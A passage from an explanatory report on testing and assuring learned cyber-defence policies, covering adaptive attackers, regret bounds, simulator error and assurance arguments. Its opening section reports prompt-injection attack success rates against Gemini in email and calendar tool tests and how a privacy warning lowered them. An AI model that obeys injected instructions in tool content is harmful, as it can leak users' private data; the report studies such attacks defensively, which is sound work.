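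|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search over readable text | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Repeated rewriting with feedback | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training helped in every case, but by very different amounts. In the calendar test, a tester who used only random strings would have found no successful attacks, while the branching search still succeeded almost every time. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference between the two scenarios.

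When the researchers added a warning against revealing private information, the branching search's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, since users sometimes want the model to share private data with someone they trust.

The tests left out the other protections in Google's products, so the rates do not measure how often real attacks succeeded. The tests also covered only attacks that needed a single action from the model, and the researchers suspect that some defences, including the warning, would do worse against attacks with several steps. All the figures are for models from 2025 or earlier.

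### What carries over to network defence

KataGo and Gemini have little in common with a network defender, but both were much weaker against new attacks than tests with old ones suggested. Testing a defender against past attacks, such as the B-line and Meander scripts, can show that it still handles them. An attacker trained against the finished policy can also look for weaknesses that nobody has recorded.

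The old attacks are still worth keeping. They take little compute to run, they can reveal that an update has reopened an old weakness, and some work on policies they were not trained against. The ninth attacker won 36% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had trained only against the other line of defenders. An intruder who cannot obtain a particular policy may therefore be able to practise on a similar one.

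The percentages from Go do not carry over to network defence. A Go attacker sees the whole board and can practise on an exact copy of the game, while an intruder usually sees only part of the network and may have to practise on a poor imitation of it. This should make an attack on a network harder to train. But KataGo was trained for tens of thousands of GPU-days and searches before every move. A network defender with much less training and no search may have weaknesses that are easier to find.

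Network owners also have reason to be careful about testing on a smaller system. The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and one of the attackers needed 15 by 15. KataGo plays almost perfectly on very small boards, so attackers have less to exploit. The attackers had trained mostly on full-sized boards, and more practice on small ones might have uncovered other attacks. Even so, a policy that withstands every attack on a simulated network of ten machines may have weaknesses that appear only with hundreds.

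The tester also has to decide which roles an attacker can play. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that act as bystanders and affect their targets only through the shared environment. They report that these attackers reduced trained agents' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the video game StarCraft II. On a company network, the equivalent might be a supplier's account that never touches the protected servers but can change the traffic the defender sees. A test that allows only direct attacks on those servers would miss this attack.

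## What changes when the policy cannot be updated after deployment?

If a policy is optimal and the game stays the same, freezing the policy does not increase the worst-case expected loss. A defender in the two-server game who inspects A with probability 3/4 loses 0.75 a night on average, whichever server the attacker raids. The attacker cannot raise that average, even by reading the policy, watching it for years and changing tactics every night. Over 365 nights, the expected loss is about 274.

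The same is true of any two-player zero-sum game that the defender has modelled correctly. An optimal policy π* satisfies

u(π*, α) ≤ v for every attacker strategy α,

where u is the attacker's expected gain and v is the game value. "Every strategy" includes those an attacker would choose after studying π*, so the owner could publish the policy on the day of release and never change it. Only the random draws have to stay secret.

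Updates could still help against a weak attacker, because a defender who noticed a crude script's habits could exploit them. But the guarantee doesn't depend on updates. Freezing the policy does harm when training has not found an optimal policy, or when the real game differs from the one the policy was trained for.

### Reacting within a fixed policy

A policy with fixed parameters can still respond to events. It can restore a server after an alert or, like the CAGE 1 winner, choose between two specialists according to which attacker seems to be present. Updating the policy changes those parameters, for example by training the network further on alerts from the live system.

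A fixed policy with a long memory can behave like one that is updated after deployment. Suppose the defender counts the raids on each server for a year and uses a fixed formula to adjust its inspection probabilities. The policy is technically fixed because nobody changes the formula, but an attacker can influence the counts, and a tester who examined only single nights would miss most of what the policy can do. An assurance claim should therefore state how long the policy's memory lasts, and the tests should cover histories of that length.

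### How a frozen policy goes wrong

The policy may have been exploitable from the start. In tests reported in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, the B-line and Meander scripts never disrupted the operational server when CardiffUni, the winner of CAGE 2, defended it. An attacker trained against CardiffUni, with no new actions, disrupted the server in 66% of time steps. That attack will keep working as long as CardiffUni is not updated.

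Attackers may also gain actions that the model left out. The same experiments added two such actions, flooding machines with traffic as a distraction and a quieter exploit that *Monitor* detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. The KEEP defender had resisted every attacker in the original network, but trained attackers disrupted the operational server in 43% of time steps with flooding, 71% with the quiet exploit and 63% with both. Retraining KEEP against these attackers cut the figures to 8% or less, though its losses to the old scripts grew slightly. But the researchers tested the retrained defender only on attackers it had trained against, and the Go results suggest that a new attacker might do better.

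Even an ordinary change to the network can make a learned policy perform worse. In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) tested recovery policies on eight virtual servers under real attacks. Partway through one test, they started extra background processes, which changed the usual pattern of alerts. A policy trained with PPO had an average cost of 19.7 under stable conditions and 49.7 in the test with the extra processes. A rule that restored servers every fifth step had a cost of 168 in both cases because it ignored the alerts.

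The owner's priorities can change too. Suppose the company moves its customer records to server B, so that a successful raid there yields 4 instead of 1. The old optimal policy still inspects B only one night in four, so an attacker who raids B gains 3 a night on average. A new optimal policy would inspect A with probability 3/7 and lose about 1.71 a night.

### What freezing costs in the two-server game

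The earlier learned policy inspects A with probability 0.6 and has an exploitability of 0.45. If the owner freezes it, an attacker who raids A every night gains 1.2 × 365 = 438 over a year, about 164 more than the game value over the same period.

A defender who learns from each raid can do better without knowing the optimal policy. One way is to use Hedge, a standard online learning method that keeps one weight for "inspect A" and one for "inspect B", equal at first. Each evening the defender picks a server with probability proportional to its weight. Each morning the defender sees where the attacker went, calculates the loss each choice would have caused, and multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss). η sets the speed of learning and is about 0.04 here.

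The usual measure of such a method is its regret, meaning its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. With N options and losses between 0 and M, Hedge's expected regret over T nights is at most

M × √(T ln N / 2), which here is 3 × √(365 × ln 2 / 2) ≈ 34.

This bound compares Hedge with the better of two fixed choices, but it also holds against the game value. If the attacker raids A on a fraction q of nights, always inspecting A loses 1 − q a night on average, and always inspecting B loses 3q. The smaller of these is at most 0.75, which is the game value. Hedge therefore loses at most 34 more than the game value over the year, compared with 164 for the frozen policy.

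| Nights | Frozen policy's worst-case loss above the game value | Upper limit for Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 365 | 164 | 34 |
| 1,460 | 657 | 67 |

The frozen policy's excess loss grows in proportion to time, while the limit on Hedge's excess loss grows with the square root of time, provided that the defender sets η for the intended period. A frozen policy with exploitability below 34/365, or about 0.09, would have an excess loss over the year below Hedge's limit. In this game, any policy that inspects A with probability between about 0.72 and 0.84 meets this condition.

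Hedge's bound assumes full feedback, meaning that the defender learns each morning what every choice would have lost. With two servers this is easy, because the defender's own loss shows which one the attacker raided. On a real network, an intrusion may go unnoticed for months, and nobody knows what isolating a different machine would have done. The bound also assumes that the attacker chooses each raid without seeing the defender's random choice for that night.

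### Switching among prepared policies

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called PROTECTED that needs much less feedback. The defender trains a small set of policies before deployment, then picks one at random for each episode and shifts the probabilities towards those that have earned more reward. The only feedback it needs is the total reward of the policy it used. The attacker falsifies what the policy observes, as in the smoothing certificates described earlier.

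With n prepared policies and episodes of H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode over T episodes is at most

2H × √(n ln n / T).

Less feedback slows learning. With five policies, it takes about 3,200 episodes to guarantee an average regret below 10% of the maximum reward. Hedge's formula gives about 80, because Hedge gets feedback on all five policies from every episode. If an episode is a serious intrusion and one happens each week, 3,200 episodes take about 60 years. Learning was faster in the experiments with simulated walking robots, where the defender identified the best of five policies within 800 episodes.

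The guarantee compares the defender only with the best prepared policy. A policy outside the set might do much better against some attacker, so the largest such difference has to be added to the bound. Liu and colleagues prove that avoiding this gap by competing with every possible policy isn't always feasible, because no algorithm can guarantee, for every problem and attacker, regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes and only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses an attacker who can make one state look like another that behaves very differently, so the result may not apply when attackers can make only small changes.

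A small set of policies prepared in advance may not be enough either. Liu and colleagues describe a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4, where H is the number of steps. Avoiding that gap over 20 steps would take more than a million policies. Their robots were far easier to protect, and three policies were enough to beat earlier methods. With five policies, a simulated walker scored 5,803 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,722 for the best earlier method. They did not test the method on cyber defence.

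Prepared policies help with assurance because a tester can examine all of them before release. If no attacker can gain more than L in an episode against any one of them, switching policies between episodes can't raise that limit, as long as the attacker starts each episode from the same position. This condition fails if an intruder keeps a foothold from one episode to the next.

### Recomputing the defence from a model

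Hammar and Li's recovery system keeps its trained base policy but checks each decision by simulation, a technique called rollout. At each step, it estimates the state of the network from the alerts. It then simulates each possible action, looking a few steps ahead and using the base policy for the steps after that, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. When the network changes, someone updates the simulator, and the system's decisions change without retraining.

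In the test with extra background processes, rollout's average loss was 20.9, compared with 20.1 under stable conditions. Adapting took 19 seconds, while retraining with PPO took more than 30 minutes on the same hardware. Hammar and colleagues also changed CAGE 2 so that decoys stopped working after 20 steps. CardiffUni's loss to B-line rose from about 14 to 57, and rollout's rose from about 13 to 38. So some of the damage came from losing the decoys, which replanning could not restore, and about 20 points came from failing to adapt.

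If the simulated costs are exact, rollout does at least as well as the base policy. Its distance from the optimum is also at most

2αˡ/(1 − α)

times the error in the base policy's cost, where α is the discount on future costs and l is the number of steps it looks ahead. This can be a very weak limit. With α = 0.99 and two steps, the multiplier is about 196, and it takes more than 500 steps to bring it below 1. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

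Both the guarantee and the experiments assume that the attacker's strategy does not change in response to the defence. An attacker who learns how rollout makes decisions could look for actions that the simulator predicts badly. Hammar and colleagues leave such attackers to future work.

Conjectural online learning, from the paper in which Hammar and colleagues gave the attacker full information, allows the attacker to adapt as well. The defender starts with a list of possible models of the network and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as alerts arrive. It also estimates how many steps ahead the attacker plans, which represents the attacker's computing capacity. At each step, the defender draws a model from the list, predicts the attacker's strategy and uses rollout to choose its response.

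If the chosen model correctly predicts the game over the steps the defender looks ahead, the response satisfies the same kind of bound as ordinary rollout. The probabilities settle on the models that best fit the evidence, but only if the real network stops changing. Even the best fit will be wrong if the list of models leaves out the true one. In simulations, the defender needed about five steps to tell whether an attacker planned one step ahead or two. When the number of clients changed at every step, the defender's estimate of that number never settled.

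On a virtual copy of a 64-server network, the method struck a better balance between blocking attackers and not blocking customers than two settings of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, but the attacker in that comparison followed a fixed strategy. The guarantee covers only the opponent the defender predicts, so it does not limit what a different attacker could gain.

### Attacks that never appear in the data

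A defender can learn only from attacks that happen. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study this problem in a team of agents, some of which an attacker secretly controls. The compromised agents see the team's plan and can replace their own actions before the team carries it out. The learner sees the plan and the results, but not the substitutions.

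Sun and Wang define security regret as the sum of the exploitabilities of all the policies that the learner deploys. They split it into two parts:

security regret = return regret + response gap.

Return regret is the defender's loss under the attacks that took place minus the game value, which is the worst-case loss under an optimal policy. The response gap is how much more damage a worst-case attacker would have done to the same policy. In the two-server game, the policy with p = 0.6 loses 0.6 a night to an attacker who always raids B. The game value is 0.75, so the return regret is −0.15. A best response would have taken 1.2, so the response gap is 0.6. The defender's record looks excellent, but the two measures add up to 0.45, which is the policy's exploitability.

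No learning method can close this gap on its own. Suppose a firewall has two settings, one of which contains a hole that the intruder knows about but never uses. The logs are the same whichever setting has the hole, so the defender cannot learn from them which one is safe. The defender must use one of the settings at least half the time, and that one may have the hole. Sun and Wang prove more generally that for any learning algorithm there are two situations that produce identical data, and in at least one of them the expected security regret over K episodes is at least K/2, even though the return regret is zero.

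They also give an algorithm whose expected security regret is at most the response gap plus a term that grows roughly as

H²S√(AK),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The attacker must control the same agents throughout, and the learner needs a planning procedure that nobody has shown to be efficient. The constants are also large. With ten steps, ten states and ten joint actions, the published bound is no better than the obvious limit until the learner has seen about 200 billion episodes. For now, the impossibility result is more useful to an owner. A year without serious losses cannot show that a policy is secure, whether or not the policy adapts.

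### Reasons to freeze the policy anyway

Some defenders work where updates can't easily reach them, such as on a ship or in a factory network with no internet connection. The vendor can't retrain them there, but some kinds of adaptation are still possible. PROTECTED changes only a short list of weights and could run on site. Rollout needs enough local computing power to run its simulations, and somebody has to keep the simulator accurate.

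After every update, the old test results may also no longer apply. Hammar and Li's group often had to restart PPO with different random seeds before it produced an effective policy, so a retrained policy may behave quite differently from the one it replaces. A careful owner would then repeat the attacker training and any proofs. One successful new attack on KataGo took about a month on ten processors. If a full evaluation takes a month and the network changes every week, each policy will be out of date before it is approved.

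Updating also gives the attacker a way to influence the defence. Suppose an attacker raids B for 300 nights against a defender who uses Hedge. The defender learns to inspect B almost every night and loses only about 17 in total. The attacker then switches to A for the remaining 65 nights and gains about 195, because the defender is too slow to shift its inspections to A. A frozen optimal policy would have lost about 49 over those 65 nights.

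This trick doesn't help the attacker in the two-server game. Its total for the year is about 212, less than the 274 it would have gained against the frozen optimal policy, and well within Hedge's bound. But Hedge limits the total loss, not the loss in any particular week. The trick would help if the attacker gave up little in the early raids and the late ones were worth far more, for instance because the company had just moved its payroll to A. An owner who can survive many small losses but not one large one may prefer a fixed policy with a known worst case.

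Another option is to update the policy only at set times, after checking the new data for signs of manipulation and testing the new version. The policy is frozen between updates, so its owner still needs to know how long the last evaluation remains valid.

### When a budget-based claim expires

Some claims don't weaken as attackers gain compute. The limit for an optimal policy covers every attacker, as does a hard cap on outgoing data, and both last until the network or the owner's priorities change. A claim based on an attacker budget has a shorter life. Suppose testers find that attackers using a hundred times today's realistic budget gain no more than the owner can accept. If attackers' compute grows by a factor g each year, a margin of m lasts

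t = ln m / ln g years.

For a hundredfold margin and fourfold annual growth, this gives ln 100 / ln 4, or about 3.3 years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, and fourfold is only an illustration.

| Margin in the test | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows fourfold | Compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
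| 1,000 times | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |

If attacker compute grows fourfold a year, keeping the test results valid for another 1.7 years takes ten times as much test compute. The period of validity starts when the testers set the compute budget, so a year spent on approval uses up a year of it. Once it ends, the tests no longer cover the attackers the policy may face, though the policy doesn't suddenly fail.

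The margin lasts much longer where the defence relies on cryptography. At the speed assumed earlier, searching every 128-bit seed takes about 10¹⁹ years. If that speed quadrupled every year, it would be about 32 years before an attacker could search them all within a year. Moving to a 256-bit seed would add another 64 years with almost no extra work for the defender, whereas increasing the margin for a trained policy requires more testing.

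The margin can run out even if attackers gain no compute. A better training method can find the same attack with less compute, and a published attack can invalidate the claim in a day. Attackers also have longer to work on a policy that never changes. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) simulated a defender who keeps switching a machine between operating systems. The attacker needed about 25 rounds of work to build an exploit for each system, and gained nothing until it had held the machine for three rounds in a row.

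One fixed schedule rotated through three systems, ordered so that an exploit for one was less likely to work on the next. The other picked at random from five systems. The rotation did better in 75-round engagements, but the random schedule did better in 125-round ones. After about 75 rounds, an efficient attacker had an exploit for all three systems in the rotation, so rotating them gave no further protection. Anyone who tested the schedules for only 75 rounds would have chosen the wrong one for a long deployment.

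Attackers can also become more capable by using better AI models. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that leading models can complete. That time has been doubling in less than a year.

This trend makes it hard to justify a claim that assumes attackers will stay as capable as they were on the day of the test. It doesn't give a value for g, because a model may manage longer tasks through better training or tools without the attacker using any more compute.

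## What evidence would justify deploying a fixed policy?

Testers attack a learned policy in a simulator, but the owner runs it on a real network. Before relying on the test results, the owner needs to know how much worse the worst case could be outside the simulator.

### How simulator errors change the worst case

Suppose that the simulator's probabilities for what happens next (the new state, the alert and the loss) are always close to the real ones, whatever the state and whatever the two sides do. One way to measure closeness is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any event:

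TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

If this never exceeds δ, one can imagine running the simulator and the real network side by side, with their random outcomes paired so that they match at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. While the runs match, the attacker and defender see the same things in both and make the same choices. Over H steps, the probability that the runs diverge is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ, which is no more than Hδ.

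Runs that never separate end with the same loss. Runs that do separate can differ by at most R, the range between the lowest and highest possible loss. For a policy π and an attacker α, the error in the expected loss is therefore at most

|u_real(π, α) − u_sim(π, α)| ≤ HδR.

With H = 100 and δ = 0.001, the bound HδR is a tenth of the range R. It applies to every attacker who uses only modelled actions, including attackers that nobody has trained. The worst case over these attackers therefore also shifts by at most HδR, so an upper limit proved in the simulator holds on the real network once the tester adds HδR to it.

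An error of a tenth of the range can still be large. In a 100-step run of CAGE 2, the range is around 1,000 points, because the defender loses 10 points for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server. The permitted error is then about 100 points, while the two competition entries described earlier lost between 17 and 58 points in total. The bound roughly halves if the defender can lose no more than R/H points in any single step, because runs that separate late then have few steps left in which their scores can differ.

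The bound gets looser as intrusions get longer. A month has 43,200 one-minute steps, so the same δ gives a bound of 43 times the range, which rules out no possible outcome.

Measuring δ is also hard. Suppose the simulator assumes that *Restore* always evicts the attacker. By the zero-success formula, showing that *Restore* fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing all 145 defender actions this way would take about 435,000 trials for just one network state and one attacker action. In practice, testers can check only the situations they think of, and an attacker may steer the network into others.

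The two-server game shows that the bound covers errors in the simulator's probabilities but not raids that the simulator leaves out. Suppose an inspection misses 10% of raids in reality but none in the simulator. Against the optimal policy, raiding A then gains 0.975 a night instead of 0.75. The increase of 0.225 is within the bound of 1 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. But suppose the simulator also left out a third server worth 5. The defender never inspects it, so an attacker who raids it gains 5 every night. The simulator has no probabilities for that raid, so no value of δ covers it.

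### What reviews of research practice found

In a 2026 review, McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers, selected from 1,603, for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Several common faults weaken worst-case claims, including the lack of evidence that training had settled.

| Fault, in full or in part | Share of papers | Effect on a worst-case claim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training settings | 68.2% | Nobody else can repeat the attacker search |
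| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 66.7% | One unlucky attacker can make a policy look safe |
| Hidden information ignored | 60.6% | The policy may have blind spots that an attacker can use |
| Changing conditions ignored | 54.5% | The result may hold only for one attacker or network |
| Oversimplified environment | 40.9% | The simulator may omit the attack that matters |
| Unrealistic deployment assumptions | 28.8% | The policy may need data that the owner can't supply |

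Two reviewers separately judged each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous, so these counts probably aren't exaggerated. But only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence, and the review excluded systems with several learning agents. It therefore provides little evidence of how common these faults are in work that trains attackers and defenders together.

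McFadden and colleagues also tested defenders in MiniCAGE, where the defender normally moves before the attacker at each step. A defender trained in that order lost 17.2 points when tested in the same order and 72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost 15.8 points when tested in that order and 21.0 when the defender moved first. Real networks don't take turns, and a programmer might choose the order without much thought, but that choice can change the loss fourfold.

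Their results also show why varied training is not enough. A defender trained against both scripts lost 40.2 points against B-line and 79.2 against Meander. One trained only against Meander lost 79.0 against B-line and 61.0 against Meander. Mixed training lowered the average loss from 70 points to about 60, but the larger loss stayed at about 79.

Training in a simplified environment can weaken the attacker too. SQIRL is a program that learns to find places where a website lets an intruder send commands to its database. When it trained only on sites that did not filter their inputs, it found 88.7% of the flaws on similar sites but 29.8% of those behind filters. Training on both kinds of site raised the share it found behind filters to 41.1%. A tester who trains attackers in a simplified network may likewise underestimate what attackers could do on the real one.

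*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. It records expert opinion and doesn't count faults in published studies. Several of its authors also worked on the McFadden review, so its agreement with that review is not independent confirmation.

Hicks and colleagues divide the simulator gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning that network into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a learning program needs. A perfect copy of the network would close only the virtualisation gap. The policy could still depend on what workshop participants called "magic" observations, such as a list of the machines an attacker has compromised, which no real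 monitoring tool could reliably provide.

They recommend comparing simple simulators with networks that run real software, and using attackers that adapt. They also warn against using fixed-length runs by default, since some intruders wait months or years before they act. Average reward isn't enough to judge a policy, because the policy was trained to optimise it, so testers should also record which machines the attacker reaches and how. An assurance claim should therefore state its limit in losses that matter to the owner, such as hours of downtime.

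### Testing in the UK's defence programme

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) made some progress towards this. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research agency of the Ministry of Defence, funded it until March 2025. Frazer-Nash led the work on defenders, and the defence company QinetiQ evaluated them.

QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase test process that repeatedly gathers evidence and updates a list of risks. In a demonstration, other companies trained defenders in the PrimAITE simulator. QinetiQ tested the defenders there and moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. QinetiQ scored the defenders by how far the network's users could still achieve four military and network objectives.

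The evaluators first measured the network with no attack and no defender. They then measured the damage from attacks, how well the defender restored the network, and any harm the defender did when nobody was attacking. That harm is easy to overlook because a policy that keeps wiping healthy machines can look very secure.

The move to PalisAIDE revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, but QinetiQ doesn't give figures for how these differences affected performance. According to Hicks and colleagues, a 2025 paper by J. Short reports some success in transferring a defender between the two environments after significant engineering effort.

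The demonstration used only two types of attacker, which is its main weakness as evidence for a worst-case claim. Other teams planned harder tests. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) announced that BAE Systems was working with teams from CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, to test defenders against attackers and networks they had not seen. Accenture was to run the programme's first exercise with human attackers. The newsletter gives no results for either.

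#### The 2023 roadmap and what followed

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and CSET at Georgetown University, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. It proposed steps for getting such systems from the laboratory into use.

Experts interviewed for the report wanted a system to cope with changing threats and to work on networks unlike its training environment. They also wanted it to log its decisions, show operators what it is doing, let them redirect or stop it, and resist theft and tampering. The report recommended larger simulators, shared test facilities, data sharing and competitions. It also recommended that policymakers set thresholds for how capable and trustworthy an agent must be before it may act alone, with stricter thresholds for riskier decisions.

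Some of this has happened, though not necessarily because of the report. QinetiQ (2024) released PrimAITE for others to use, and ARCD built a test facility with separate evaluators. The thresholds took longer, and in April 2025 QinetiQ still listed frameworks for accepting autonomous agents as work to be done.

Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (May 2025) presents the research as evidence that autonomous responses are feasible, but doesn't report a system in service. The more modest near-term uses in the newsletter included simulated attackers and user traffic for a military training range, and trials of tools that help human analysts. The Ministry of Defence may have adopted more since then.

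### An assurance argument for the network agent

Without an official threshold, the owner has to make the case directly. An assurance argument states a claim, breaks it into supporting claims and gives the evidence for each. For the small company network in the opening section, the main claim might be:

*In an intrusion of up to 100 hours, no attacker within the stated budget can cause an expected 10 hours or more of downtime on the operational server.*

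Downtime includes any hours when the defender itself takes the server offline. Suppose that, under the budget, the attacker starts with one user machine, the network layout and a copy of the policy, but not its random draws. The attacker also has 10,000 machine-hours to search for an attack. Lohn and colleagues measured 3.15 milliseconds to simulate one step of CAGE 2 and 0.97 milliseconds for a winning defender to choose its action. At that speed, 10,000 machine-hours is enough for more than 80 million runs of 100 steps.

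Suppose the strongest attacker that the search found causes at most 4 hours of downtime, taking the upper end of the confidence interval from fresh runs. Each simulated step represents one hour, so it can contribute at most one hour of downtime. The testers put δ at 0.0005, and the tighter version of the simulator bound then adds about 2.5 hours. The total is about 6.5 hours, which leaves about 3.5 hours for better attacks that the search missed.

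No amount of attacker training can prove that 3.5 hours is enough. If the testers could prove that no attack in the simulator causes more than 7 hours of downtime, the total would be 9.5 hours and the claim would no longer depend on the search for attacks.

| Supporting claim | Acceptable evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The budget covers the expected attackers | Records of past intrusions, and estimates of what likely attackers can spend and share | A likely attacker has more compute, or can see the random draws |
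| The search was strong enough | Several methods and many seeds find planted weaknesses, and more compute brings no further gain | Any attacker within the budget exceeds the limit, or a simple script beats the trained attackers |
| The simulator is faithful enough | Outcomes match those on a copy of the network running real software | An attack works on the copy but is missing from the simulator, or errors exceed δ |
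| Losses outside the claim are contained | Backups, rate limits and manual shutdown work in tests without the policy's help | The policy or an intruder can switch off one of these controls |

The owner should set the attacker's compute budget before seeing any results. Otherwise, when an attacker succeeds with 9,000 machine-hours, the owner will be tempted to decide that 5,000 was more realistic.

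McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs for the search, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. These numbers are meant for estimating typical performance, but a worst-case claim depends on the most damaging run, so the owner should treat these numbers as a minimum.

Testers can check the simulator by replaying the strongest attacks on the more realistic copy. If one run on the copy takes ten hours, 10,000 machine-hours allow only 1,000 runs, so most of the training still has to happen in the simulator. Replaying removes simulator error only for the attacks replayed. An attack that does more damage on the copy than in the simulator is a particularly bad sign, because the search may have discarded similar attacks as too weak.

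The last supporting claim is needed because the main claim covers only one kind of harm on one server, and not stolen data or an attacker with ten times the budget. The controls that limit such losses must work even when the policy fails completely. Testers can check this by replacing the policy with one that chooses the most harmful actions it can.

All four supporting claims have to hold. If the owner is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

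### When to withdraw the policy

The argument for deploying a fixed policy applies to one network, one set of attacks and one attacker compute budget. The owner should decide in advance which changes would invalidate it, since few people will want to switch off a defence that seems to be working, even though a year without incidents does not justify keeping the policy.

The simulator can become inaccurate when the network gains new machines or monitoring tools, or when ordinary traffic changes, as the experiment with extra background processes showed. The logs can reveal changes that nobody reported. For example, suppose the simulator gives an action a 95% chance of success, but the action fails 10 times in 50 attempts on the live network. If the simulator were right, the chance of at least 10 failures would be about 1 in 6,000.

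If a new class of attack gives attackers an action that the simulator lacks, neither the search nor the simulator bound covers that action. The owner should withdraw the policy even if nobody has used the action against this network. The owner can redeploy the policy if it passes a new search that includes the action.

**A successful attack can come to require less compute.** Suppose the testers found an attack that causes 15 hours of downtime but takes 50,000 machine-hours to find. That exceeds the attacker's compute budget, so the claim still holds. If a new training method later finds the same attack in 8,000 machine-hours, or somebody publishes it, the claim becomes false even though the policy and the network haven't changed.

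The policy should also have an expiry date, based on how fast attackers' compute is growing.

If the learned policy is withdrawn, something else has to defend the network, perhaps hand-written rules or a human team. If this fallback is easier to beat, an intruder might cause strange readings to make the owner switch to it. The fallback therefore needs its own tests and limit on losses before the learned policy goes into service.

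### Who should run the attacker search

Developers know where their policy is likely to be weak, but they also want it to pass. With the image-classifier defences described earlier, outsiders found attacks that the authors had missed. An independent team should therefore run the final search, with a budget that the developers can't reduce. The developers should hand over the policy, the training records and every attacker they have found, so that the new team doesn't spend its budget finding the same attackers again.

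ARCD had different teams develop and evaluate agents, but QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* explains that the evaluators also supplied the environments in which developers trained their agents. This made the work easier to compare, but if the PrimAITE simulator lacks an attack, both teams will miss it. A separate team with its own simulator, or human attackers on a realistic copy of the network, would be more likely to find it.

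The search also produces working attackers. Lohn and colleagues warn that these could do serious harm if they leak, and suggest deleting or securing them. Deletion is safer, but the owner needs the old attackers to test later versions of the policy. As a reasonable compromise, the independent team could keep the attackers on an isolated system and give the owner only the test results.

### The risk of false confidence

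An assurance argument can make a weak case look rigorous. In the example, the 4 hours came from a measurement, the 2.5 from a formula with an estimated δ, and the remaining 3.5 only from the limit the owner chose. Added together, they seem equally well supported. McFadden and colleagues warn that policies which do well in simplified tests can create a false sense of security, and a formal document might make this worse by discouraging further questions.

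This is a good reason to distrust a bare verdict of "assured". But an owner who refuses to write the argument down still has to decide whether to deploy, and will rely on the same assumptions without listing them. A written argument lets a critic challenge the 3.5-hour figure. The owner could pay an outside reviewer to look for findings that would defeat each claim, and publish both the failed and successful searches.

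The owner can also give the policy less freedom where the evidence is weak. Lohn and colleagues suggest matching an agent's autonomy to the complexity of each action and the harm a mistake could cause. The network agent might monitor machines and place decoys on its own, but need human approval before it restores the operational server. Waiting for approval gives a fast attacker more time, so the simulator must include the delay and the testers must repeat the attacker search with it.
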